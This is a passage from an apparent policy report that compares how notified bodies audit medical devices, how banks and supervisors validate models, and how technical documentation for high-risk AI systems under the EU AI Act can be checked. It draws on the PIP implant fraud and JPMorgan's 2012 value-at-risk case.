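Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Its documentation listed a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. Before each audit, staff removed the containers of industrial material and prepared records that matched the documentation. Surgeons noticed an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency inspected the factory and discovered the substitution. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

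PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. It had approved PIP's quality management system and examined the design documentation, and it made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. In those ten years it never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Schmitt, a German patient, argued in court that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, since PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

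In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, decided in February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body did have to be alert and, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties.

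National courts then came to different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had no cause for suspicion. In another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. French courts contradicted one another for years before the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has always said that PIP deceived it too.

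The German reasoning shows a weakness in the old duty. A notified body had to investigate further only if it was suspicious, but it was unlikely to become suspicious while it saw only what PIP had prepared. Auditors could check whether the paperwork was in order, and PIP's was, because PIP had written it for them.

The EU changed how notified bodies audit manufacturers before most of these cases were over. In a 2013 recommendation, the European Commission asked notified bodies to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every three years, or to visit a critical subcontractor or crucial supplier instead if that was likely to be more effective. The EU also began to send joint teams, with experts from the Commission and other member states, to assess the notified bodies. The MDR later made unannounced audits compulsory but required only one every five years. At that rate, PIP might have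 faced as few as two in the ten years of TÜV Rheinland's visits. These would have been much harder to prepare for, though, and comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made would probably have uncovered the fraud even in an announced audit.

### Capacity, time and cost

These audits take skilled people, and the sector has been short of them. The MDR, which took effect in May 2021, set stricter requirements for both new devices and those already on the market. When the European Commission proposed reforms in December 2025, it counted 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. It attributed the risk of device shortages to the limited capacity of notified bodies and to manufacturers who weren't ready.

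Notified bodies had a large backlog in the early years of the MDR. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, and manufacturers were reporting an average wait of 13 to 18 months. Certificates under the older directives were due to expire by May 2024. To keep those devices on the market, legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, subject to conditions. The French Sénat, citing the Commission, reports that 60% of health professionals had faced a risk of shortages between 2022 and 2024. It concludes that the repeated extensions have made it increasingly obvious that the 2017 rules are unsuitable.

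An extension keeps useful devices in hospitals, but it may let devices assessed under weaker rules stay on sale for years. It also disadvantages manufacturers who prepared early, since they paid for a new certificate while their competitors waited.

The Commission has now set time limits. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), which applies from 25 February 2027, a notified body has at most:

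| Stage | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Review of the application and signing of the contract | 30 days |
| Quality-system audit | 120 days |
| Review of each technical file, in parallel with the audit | 90 days |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days |

For the fracture software, that makes 170 days, just under six months. The notified body may stop the clock while it waits for answers, up to four times in the audit, four times in the file review and once in each of the other two stages. The two sides agree how long each stop lasts, and the regulation sets no fixed maximum, so a company that is slow to answer could still wait a year or more. If the notified body runs out of time, it must continue the assessment and can't refuse a certificate just because the deadline has passed.

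Prices are harder to compare. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, but an hourly rate is a poor guide to the final bill. The Commission found that their quotations varied so much in content that manufacturers couldn't reliably estimate the total cost. Under the new rules, a quotation must break down the expected costs, and the notified body must explain in advance any increase of more than 10%. By 30 April each year, starting in 2028, each notified body must also publish a report on how long its assessments took and their median cost.

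The same regulation narrows the assessment at renewal. The Commission found that some notified bodies reviewed a few selected documents while others nearly repeated the initial assessment. From late 2027, notified bodies must focus on what has changed, what users have reported and whether the company has fixed earlier failings. This saves money, but the renewal assessment five years later is less likely to reveal an error that the first reviewers missed.

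Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, warns that its members may also need a new designation under the AI Act. It expects that member states may not be able to start the procedure until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the notified bodies and then assess the devices. It also expects the lack of harmonised standards to make each assessment more complex. Team-NB has an interest in easy designation, because its members want to sell these assessments. But its warning is consistent with what happened under the MDR, when the rules also came well before the capacity to apply them.

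### The reform proposal

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both device regulations. *Medical devices*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), reports that an earlier evaluation found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients.

Fewer devices would need a notified body under the proposal. Under the revised Rule 11, software would start in class I and move up only if its use is risky enough. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much would change, since the wording could still put software in class IIa merely for being used in "non-serious situations". If the change works as the Commission intends, AI that drops to class I would no longer need a notified body, and so would lose its high-risk status as a medical device under the AI Act. The Act's requirements on training data, logs and human oversight would then no longer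 apply to it, unless it also fell under Annex III. The fracture software would presumably stay in a higher class, given the harm a missed fracture can do.

Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would instead review devices periodically, in proportion to their risk, and could carry out some audits remotely. Remote audits may work almost as well for software companies, since an auditor can examine code, test data and change records over a secure connection, but at PIP an auditor on a video call would have seen only what the company chose to show.

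The proposal would also cut notified bodies' fees by at least half for the smallest companies and by at least a quarter for other small ones. The Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, records broad support for the reform among member states. Several worried, however, that the discounts could endanger the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small companies themselves. Several were also cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

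The Commission wanted to remove most of the AI Act's direct requirements for medical devices and take them into account in later device rules. Parliament and the Council decided against this in May 2026, and the amending regulation of July kept devices within the Act, though the Commission can remove overlapping requirements. MedTech Europe responded that the reform of the device rules was now the "critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns.

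Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The committee therefore seems to have reopened the question that the July amendments had settled. As of June, Parliament aimed to adopt its position in early 2027. It must then agree on a text with the Council, so the current rules will apply for some time.

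Both industries appeal to patients' interests, and both have money at stake. Manufacturers pay for the audits and lose sales while they wait. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) also asks the EU to join an international programme in which one quality-system audit serves several countries, and to accept the programme's certificates for the CE mark. That would spare manufacturers duplicate audits, and it needn't weaken the checks if the shared audit is as strict as the European one.

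Notified bodies sell audits, so they lose income when audits are reduced in number or scope. They include TÜV Rheinland, a member of the TÜV-Verband. Team-NB has proposed its own additions to the system of periodic reviews, as RAPS reports in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*. It also objected to the draft time limits when the Commission published them in December 2025, according to the consultancy Casus Consulting. Its members know best how long a careful review takes, but the limits are meant to constrain them. The yearly reports on duration and cost should make such claims easier to check. However, they won't include the number of faults auditors found, which a regulator would need to know before deciding how many audits to give up.

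## How banks and their supervisors validate financial models

Banks check their statistical models mainly with their own staff, whereas the maker of the fracture software pays an outside organisation to check its product. For some bank models, a public supervisor then decides whether the bank may rely on the results.

Supervisors care because some of these models affect how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses. The minimum depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, meaning its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a weight that rises with its risk. A bank can use standard weights or, with permission, calculate its own using "internal models".

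Suppose a large bank in the euro area has €10 billion of mortgages and a model that estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year. If the average estimate is 1%, and the bank expects to lose 20% of a loan when the borrower defaults, the formula in the EU's capital rules requires about €200 million of capital, before any floors or buffers. If the estimate is 0.5%, the requirement falls to about €125 million. The bank therefore benefits from a model that underestimates defaults, at least until those defaults occur.

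### Who checks what

Developers choose the data and the method, build the model and test it. A separate validation unit then looks for weaknesses in their work. Internal audit checks whether the developers and validators follow the bank's procedures and whether those procedures work. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) from the US Federal Reserve and two other regulators, internal audit would generally evaluate whether the bank manages its models rigorously, rather than repeat the validation.

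The validators' place in the organisation affects how freely they can criticise. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, accepts three arrangements in its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026). Developers and validators can work in two units under different senior managers, in two units under the same senior manager, or as separate staff within one unit. The ECB expects large and complex banks to choose the first, and considers the last suitable only for some smaller ones. Where the two groups share a manager or a unit, internal audit, which reports directly to the bank's top management, should regularly check that the extra safeguards work.

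### Effective challenge

US regulators call the validators' task "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes, from development to monitoring. Validators need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the organisation to get the model changed.

A bank's validation can fail if the validator lacks the knowledge, incentive or authority to challenge a model. A validator who has only worked with simple regressions may not know how neural networks tend to fail. One whose bonus depends on mortgage sales has a reason to overlook faults. And a validator who finds a serious fault achieves little if the head of mortgage lending can launch the model anyway. Validators need the authority to reject a model or restrict its use, for example to loans below a certain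 size, until the developers have fixed it.

The previous US guidance, SR 11-7 of 2011, put more weight on that authority. It called for validators to have explicit power to challenge developers and take their findings to senior managers. The 2026 text still mentions standing and influence, but adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. A separate department can indeed approve models without scrutinising them properly, but rigour takes an outsider much longer to check than a reporting line, because the outsider has to read the reviews.

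### One model from development to annual review

To develop a mortgage default model, a bank's developers start with records of past mortgages and mark which borrowers defaulted. A borrower is in default after 90 days in arrears on a significant amount, or earlier if the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay. The second test needs human judgement, so two loan officers may label the same borrower differently. The ECB expects banks to have clear guidelines for such labels and to check regularly that different people don't apply them in systematically different ways. The developers then sort borrowers into grades by characteristics such as income, loan size and payment history, and estimate a default rate for each grade.

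They must document all this well enough for a qualified third party to understand the model independently and replicate its development and implementation. This is more demanding than Annex IV of the AI Act, which requires a detailed description of a system, but not one from which someone else could rebuild it. The bank also enters the model in a register with its owner, permitted uses, main weaknesses and changes.

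**Initial validation.** The validators review the reasoning behind the model and may build a rival model for comparison (see "Methods for checking technical documentation"). Suppose they notice that the developers calculated the average default rate from ten calm years, in which 0.5% of borrowers defaulted each year. Including the years of the last financial crisis would raise the average to 1%. The ECB (2025) explained in a Q&A that the historical period should represent the likely range of yearly default rates, so the validators have a strong case for including the crisis years. The developers could answer that the old data overstate the risk because the bank has since stopped lending to the kind of people who defaulted in the crisis.

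The decision affects €75 million of capital, and the managers who want to use it for new loans will prefer the developers' answer. The validators need enough skill to test the claim about lending standards, and enough authority to insist on the higher figure if the evidence doesn't support the claim.

**Permission.** The bank applies to the ECB, which usually sends a team to investigate on site. The ECB can refuse permission or grant it with conditions. For example, it can set a deadline for fixing a weakness and make the bank add a surcharge to its estimates until the weakness is fixed. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and banks' requests for a new model or a material change triggered more than 90% of them (ECB, 2026).

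Since 1 October 2026, a bank can usually introduce a material change to a credit-risk model shortly after it submits a complete application, without waiting for an investigation. Its internal control function must first credibly confirm that the revised model meets the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. To limit what the bank can gain from a mistaken confirmation, the ECB doesn't let risk weights fall below 98% of their current level until it has investigated on site. If a revised mortgage model cut the bank's capital requirement from €200 million to €180 million, the bank would still have to hold €196 million in the meantime.

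The ECB relies more on the bank's own validators but withholds most of the benefit until it has done its own review. The AI Act has no similar restriction for self-certification, so the maker of the CV tool can sell as many copies as it likes from the day it signs its declaration.

The permission has no expiry date, but the validation unit must review the model every year. As part of the review, the unit compares predicted defaults with actual defaults (see "Methods for checking system logs"). Suppose interest rates have risen, and borrowers with variable-rate mortgages now default twice as often as the model predicted. The validators record a finding and give the developers six months to correct the estimates. Until then, the bank adds a margin to the default estimates for those borrowers.

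Banks also need to make sure that staff act on such findings. When internal audit identifies a weakness, the ECB considers it best practice for the audit committee or the responsible managers to approve a plan of action, and for the auditors to monitor whether the staff concerned carry it out on time. The bank should discuss progress at least once a year and send its supervisor a summary of the audit results and open findings. An AI provider that follows Annex VI of the AI Act may also set itself deadlines, but no authority receives a list of its open findings.

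### What the ECB found on inspection

Before the ECB trusted banks' own controls this far, it inspected their models from 2016 to 2021 in its targeted review of internal models. Investors and supervisors had noticed that banks with similar loans reported quite different risk weights. Some of this variation reflected real differences in risk, but some came from how each bank had interpreted the rules. The review was meant to reduce the unjustified variation.

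Investigators recorded more than 5,000 findings in 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to the ECB's 2021 report on the project. The review and related model changes raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12%. At the basic minimum capital requirement of 8%, that increase corresponds to about €22 billion of additional capital.

The banks already had validation units, and a supervisor had approved the models they were using, but the ECB's investigators evidently still found a lot. The number of findings overstates how much the validators had missed, though. A finding could be anything from a gap in the documentation to a serious underestimate of risk, validators may have already reported some of the problems, and the ECB interpreted the rules more uniformly than national supervisors had. The rise in risk-weighted assets is the better measure, because it includes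 only faults and changes that affected the result. It still measures what the ECB's rules required, and doesn't show that the new estimates predict losses better. Research on whether banks understate their risks is in "Whether independent auditors find more than self-assessors".

The ECB now says that the review, together with related work by the European Banking Authority, substantially improved both the models' compliance and the quality of the units that review them independently. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it ran the review and now wants to inspect less. But it plans to use the time saved to investigate where the risk is higher, for instance when a model's results are far from those of other banks with similar loans. This is sensible, because a supervisor that sees dozens of banks can make comparisons that a validator inside one bank usually can't.

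### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. Traders in London had built the position for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. The bank's validators had approved a faulty risk model that helped the traders build the position.

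The bank limited the office's "value at risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan defined it so that losses should exceed the estimate on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. An analyst in the office, who had never built a value-at-risk model, was already working on a new one. The bank approved it at the end of the month. The new model cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without any reduction in the position.

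JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group for this purpose. A task force of the bank's own managers investigated what had gone wrong and reported in January 2013 that the group had not been rigorous enough and had accepted limited backtesting (comparing the model's past predictions with what then happened). It also found some evidence that the office had pressed the group to hurry. The reviewers knew that staff ran the model by copying and pasting figures through a chain of spreadsheets. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office didn't, and the reviewers failed to follow up.

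One of the spreadsheets miscalculated how much rates had changed. It was supposed to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the correct result would be 1 divided by 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 divided by 5, or 20%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every measured change and made the market look calmer than it was.

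The traders roughly tripled the size of the portfolio in the first three months of 2012. The bank dropped the new model in May and returned to the old one. The losses came from the trades, not the spreadsheet error, and the bank also failed to act on other warnings. But the new model removed one warning just as it was being triggered.

Formally, the bank had most of what effective challenge requires. SR 11-7 had been in force since April 2011, and the review group was separate from the traders and could have refused approval. Its members either didn't feel able to use that power or saw no reason to. A reviewer who had recalculated a few rows by hand might well have found the error in an afternoon, and the estimate had suddenly halved, which was a good reason to try. The bank's federal supervisor also had a chance to question the model. A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that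 the bank had told the supervisor the new model would cut the estimate sharply, and that the supervisor had asked no questions at the time.

### Models that need no permission

A supervisor has to approve the mortgage model because the bank uses it to calculate capital. A bank can normally start using a model without asking its supervisor if the model is only for loan decisions, pricing, fraud detection or marketing.

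The ECB's detailed guide covers capital models, although the ECB expects banks to manage the risks of all their models. How thoroughly a bank validates its loan-approval score therefore depends much more on its own policy. A lender that isn't a bank may have no validation unit.

The two kinds of model overlap in practice. EU capital rules contain a "use test", which requires a bank to use its internal ratings in real decisions such as approving loans. This is meant to stop a bank from keeping a cautious model for lending and a more optimistic one for its supervisor. The ECB notes that the AI Act could affect capital models through this test, since the Act's rules on credit scoring apply to the lending use. When the bank certifies a model for that use, its validation file should leave it with considerably less work to do than the maker of the CV tool. The work saved would mostly be on accuracy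 and data quality, because the capital rules are meant to protect the bank's solvency, not its applicants.

### The rules now in force

Bank supervisors in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all expect someone other than a model's developer to challenge the model, but they differ in how firmly they insist on this and in what they count as a model.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
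|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Interagency guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7 | Supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Capital Requirements Regulation, with the ECB's guide for the banks it supervises directly |
| Legal force | Guidance only; ignoring it brings no supervisory criticism in itself | Supervisory expectations | The regulation is binding, the guide isn't |
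| Models covered | Complex quantitative models of all kinds, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | All models at banks with permission to use internal capital models | Models for calculating capital |
| Timing of validation | Generally before first use, then as the bank judges necessary | Before use, then according to the model's risk | Before use, then every year |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | No separate rules; the guide's section on machine learning could apply |
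| Vendor models | The bank should validate them, even without access to the code | The bank should hold them to the same standard as its own | The same requirements as for the bank's own models |

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance in its place. SR 11-7 expected banks to review each model at least once a year. The new guidance lets them decide how often to review a model based on its importance, and it does not cover simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or endanger itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the one of the three that supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). Loan-approval scores now come under the general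 guidance.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out tasks on its own) because both are new and changing fast, but it covers other forms of machine learning. The regulators planned to ask banks and the public for information on AI first. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

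In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these systems. It calls them "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order that applied the term to AI in general. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. A basic program that can make payments may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal memos. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks. A US bank that uses a language model to help decide on loans therefore has an idea of what an examiner might ask, but no agreed standard for validating the model.

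**United Kingdom.** SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the UK bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, applies to banks that have permission to use internal capital models, and it covers all the models those banks use. A named senior manager must be accountable for the models. The definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that summarises loan applications. The bank would then have to validate that model independently, but the statement doesn't explain how to test a system that may give two different summaries of the same application.

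**European Union.** The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide in July 2025. It defines machine-learning models by features that make them hard to check. They are highly complex and have limited explainability, and they also have many parameters, highly non-linear relationships or a need for a lot of data. The definition excludes logistic regression, the traditional method for estimating defaults. The ECB (2025) expects machine-learning models to be explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Validators, auditors and senior managers need sufficient knowledge of the techniques. A language model would probably fit the definition, but it would struggle to meet those expectations in a capital calculation.

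The June 2026 edition of the guide kept this section and removed only the material on one credit-risk estimate. The ECB (2026) stressed on publication that its guides create no new legal obligations. A bank can depart from the guide if it can show that it complies with the regulation in another way, much as an AI provider can depart from a harmonised standard.

Many banks buy models instead of building them, and the seller may refuse to reveal how they work. US regulators accept that a bank may never see the code, the data or the method. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance as well as it can, have its own staff or an outside party validate the model, and compare its results with what happens to the bank's own customers. The regulators are also reviewing their broader guidance on managing suppliers, and in November 2026 they extended the public comment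 period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

EU capital rules are stricter. If a vendor withholds information as proprietary, the bank must still satisfy its supervisor that it meets the documentation requirements, or it can't use the model to calculate its capital requirements. This gives the bank a strong argument when negotiating with the vendor. The employer who buys the CV tool has no such argument, because the AI Act doesn't require it to validate the tool before using it on applicants. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the tool and monitor how it works.

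## Methods for checking technical documentation

Notified bodies and bank validators both start with the developer's documentation. They can check it against a list in an hour or two, or spend weeks testing whether the system behaves as described. Both methods can be used on AI systems, but they find very different faults.

### What an Annex IV file contains

Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must be clear and complete enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess compliance from it. The minimum contents, in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, are:

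1. A general description of the system: its purpose, version, user interface and instructions for use, and the hardware and software it works with
2. A detailed account of its development: design choices and assumptions, pre-trained models from other companies, training data and labelling, human oversight, planned changes, cybersecurity, and tests, with logs and signed, dated reports
3. Its capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for specific groups of people, and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
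4. An explanation of why the performance measures suit the system
5. The risk management system
6. Relevant changes over the system's life
7. The harmonised standards the provider applied or, if it applied none, a detailed description of how it met the requirements instead
8. A copy of the declaration of conformity
9. The plan for monitoring the system after sale

Item 7 will be long until more standards are available, and two makers of CV tools may fill it in so differently that nobody can compare their files. Annex IV requires a description of the training data but not the data themselves. An assessor who wants to do more than read the documentation therefore needs further access, which a notified body can demand within limits (see "The two assessment routes in the EU AI Act").

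The checks below run from the weakest to the strongest:

| Check | Sector it comes from | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything missing? | Medical devices | The file |
| Can each requirement be traced to a test result? | Medical devices | The file, with risk records and full test reports |
| Does the file match the released version? | Medical devices | The file, release records and a copy of the system in use |
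| Does the method suit the purpose? | Banking | The file, samples of the data and time with the developers |
| Does a repeated test give the same result? | Banking | Test data and a way to run the system |
| Does an independently built model agree? | Banking | Labelled data, a skilled modeller and several weeks |

### Completeness

Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), which the association compiled from more than twenty of its members' guides, lists incomplete submissions first among the common causes of delay. Manufacturers mark a requirement "not applicable" without giving a reason, or leave out a relevant test report that they have. Notified bodies also don't accept abridged reports, which is sensible because an abridged report may omit the tests that failed.

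An assessor of the CV tool might find within minutes that the provider reports 92% accuracy overall but gives no figures for women or older applicants, although item 3 calls for accuracy by group. Such gaps are probably common in AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers tend to see documenting their data as time-consuming and optional, partly because they often work on several projects at once.

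A complete file can still be false, as PIP's was.

### From requirement to result

Device manufacturers use a "traceability matrix", a table that links each requirement to its origin and to the tests that show the product meets it. Team-NB also wants manufacturers to link test reports to the numbered risks in their risk assessment, because the reports alone don't show which risk each test addressed.

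For the CV tool, one row of such a table might look like this:

| Requirement | Risk | Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights (Article 9) | The tool marks down applicants with career breaks, who are more often women | The software deletes the "employment gap" field before scoring | Developers confirm that the field is empty in 500 applications | Empty in all 500 |

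Every cell in the row is filled, but the test shows only that the developers implemented the control, not that it works, because the tool can still infer a gap from the dates of each job. A better test would score pairs of applications that differ only in a two-year break. Team-NB lists mistaking implementation for effectiveness among the common faults in device files. Another is citing the instructions for use as a control without identifying the relevant passage or testing whether users understand it. The provider of the CV tool would make the same mistake if it relied on a sentence telling recruiters to review low rankings but did not observe any recruiters at work.

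Tracing finds requirements without tests, tests without a purpose, and controls that nobody has shown to work. It can't find a risk that the provider failed to list, because that risk has no row in the tracing table.

### The file and the released version

A provider may test one version of a model and attach the results to the documentation for a later one. To prevent this, Team-NB asks manufacturers to identify the final software version, show how they produced it and explain which older test reports no longer apply. If they tested a prototype or an earlier generation, they must justify relying on the results.

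*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes how a routine used in medical device factories would apply to AI that inspects implants on a production line. Before the system goes into service, engineers would check the camera models, the driver versions and the version of the script that built the software.

The "version" of an AI system includes more than its code. The CV tool's rankings also depend on its trained parameters, the way it extracts text from a CV and perhaps another company's language model. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (Team-NB and IG-NB, 2024), a questionnaire by the European and German associations of notified bodies, therefore asks whether the manufacturer keeps its data sets and data-processing software under version control. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends a written procedure for tracking changes and a person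 responsible for updating the file. In one of its examples, a start-up that sells software for deciding on employee promotions keeps its file in a wiki that records each version. An assessor could use such a record to see what the file contained on the day of a test.

A program can quickly compare the model that the provider tested with the model in use by calculating a digital fingerprint of each file. If the files differ at all, the fingerprints will too. The assessor should fingerprint the model in use at a customer's installation, because a dishonest provider could keep a matching copy to show assessors. If the tool calls another company's model over the internet, there may be no file to fingerprint. The assessor can then run a fixed set of applications through the tool and compare the scores with those on record.

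A match proves only that the provider tested the right version, not that it tested it well.

### Does the method suit the purpose?

Bank validators call this a review of "conceptual soundness". In the Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, it covers the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. US regulators accept that the theory behind some models is hard to evaluate, and suggest two more practical alternatives, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models.

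The assessor can start with the CV tool's 92% figure. Suppose it means that the tool agreed with human recruiters in 92% of cases on whether to invite an applicant. If the recruiters invited 8% of applicants, a tool that rejected everybody would also agree with them 92% of the time. The assessor should therefore ask what share of suitable applicants the tool rejects, and whether that share differs between groups. The provider should have covered this under item 4 of the file.

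The labels need the same scrutiny. A tool that learns from past invitations learns whom recruiters liked rather than who could do the job. The notified bodies' questionnaire asks manufacturers to derive their labels from the intended use and to rule out "label leakage", where the input reveals the answer. An old application might still contain the note "interview on Tuesday", and the tool would then score well in tests but fail on new applicants. Team-NB and IG-NB also ask about predictions that alter the outcome they predict. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked, so the tool's wrong rejections don't show up as errors in later hiring data.

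Reviewers can find a badly chosen measure or an unsuitable data set without running anything, but they can't tell this way whether a sound design was implemented correctly. JPMorgan's method for measuring changes in rates, for example, was reasonable on paper, but the spreadsheet that implemented it contained an error.

### Repeating the tests

Reperformance means repeating a test or calculation independently and comparing the result with the one reported. The assessor can recalculate the 92% from the individual results, which would reveal arithmetic errors or cases that the provider dropped without disclosing it. Rerunning the provider's 2,000 cases on the released system would show whether the reported result applies to that version. Neither check would reveal that the 2,000 cases were too easy, so the assessor also needs to test the system on new cases.

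Suppose a provider tests its tool on 2,000 applicants, half of whom experts judged suitable, so a tool that rejected everybody would score 50%. The provider's tool classifies 1,840 correctly, or 92%. The assessor then collects 400 new applications, has experts judge them, and finds that the tool classifies 348 correctly, or 87%.

For a sample of 400 cases with a measured accuracy of 87%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, which gives a range from 83.7% to 90.3%. The formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of cases, so the calculation here is 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13/400). The provider's larger sample has a margin of about 1.2 points. The five-point gap between the two results has a margin of about 3.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

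It would be easy to conclude that the provider's figure is wrong. But the calculation compares two random samples from the same population, and these samples may represent different ones. Suppose the tool is better at judging applications for office jobs than for warehouse jobs:

| | Tool's accuracy | Share of provider's sample | Share of assessor's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 94% | 80% | 30% |
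| Warehouse jobs | 84% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | | 92% | 87% |

The same tool produced both results, and neither side made a mistake. The assessor should first ask which jobs, countries and languages the provider sells the tool for, and then compare the results within each group. If the provider sells it only for office jobs, the assessor tested the wrong applicants. If the provider also sells it for warehouse jobs, the 92% may be correct for the provider's sample but misleading for customers who hire warehouse staff. The provider should then report the lower figure separately and explain why its test data includes so few warehouse applicants.

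If the tool also does worse within each group, the assessor has more to ask:

- Did both tests use the same version and settings?
- Did both sets of experts apply the same definition of "suitable"?
- Do any of the provider's test applicants also appear in its training data?
- Are the new applications more recent, and have jobs or CVs changed since the provider's test?

If none of these explains the gap, the provider's figure probably doesn't hold for the applicants its customers will see. The assessor may need more cases to be sure, because each group in the comparison is small. The margin of error for the 120 office applications alone is about four percentage points, and reducing the overall margin to one point would take roughly 4,300 applications.

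A different rule suits functions that should almost never fail. For high-risk inspections in device factories, Zanon Diaz and colleagues give a sample size of ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the desired confidence and R the desired reliability. With their typical values of 95% and 99%, this comes to 299 cases, and the system may not miss any of them. An assessor could test the CV tool on 299 applications with keywords hidden in white text. If the tool catches every one, the assessor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of such tricks, provided the test cases resemble the tricks that real applicants use. The rule does not suit tests of overall accuracy, where some errors are expected.

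Testing a tool on new cases doesn't help if the standard used to judge its output is wrong. For example, experts who undervalue career breaks will mark the tool correct when it does the same.

### Comparison with a challenger model

A validator can also build a second model for the same task, called a challenger, and compare the two. For the CV tool, the assessor might train a simple model that uses only qualifications, relevant experience and languages. If this model gets 91% of the 2,000 cases right, the provider would have to explain why an employer should accept a tool that is much harder to understand in return for 20 more correct decisions.

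The cases where the two models disagree are often more useful than the totals. For example, the models might disagree on 150 applicants. If many of these are people with career breaks whom the commercial tool rejects and the simple model accepts, the assessor knows to check how the commercial tool treats career breaks. This comparison can expose a problem that nobody listed as a risk, which tracing can't do.

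But two models that learn from the same labels can share the same fault. If past recruiters passed over older applicants, both models will learn to do so, and their agreement will wrongly look reassuring. The challenger model should therefore use independently collected data or labels where possible, which adds to an already high cost. An assessor can't realistically build an equivalent of a tool based on a large language model, so they will have to build a simpler model or use an existing one.

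Team-NB and IG-NB, which represent notified bodies, want the manufacturer to compare several models and to evaluate alternatives that don't use AI. But the manufacturer carries out these comparisons itself and has little reason to look for strong alternatives.

### A trial self-certification

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) examines how far developers can assess their own system. The researchers assessed software that recognises emotions from faces, made for an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer and the story on screen changes with the viewer's expression. The original software was no longer in development, so they rebuilt it, tested it, improved it and assessed it again.

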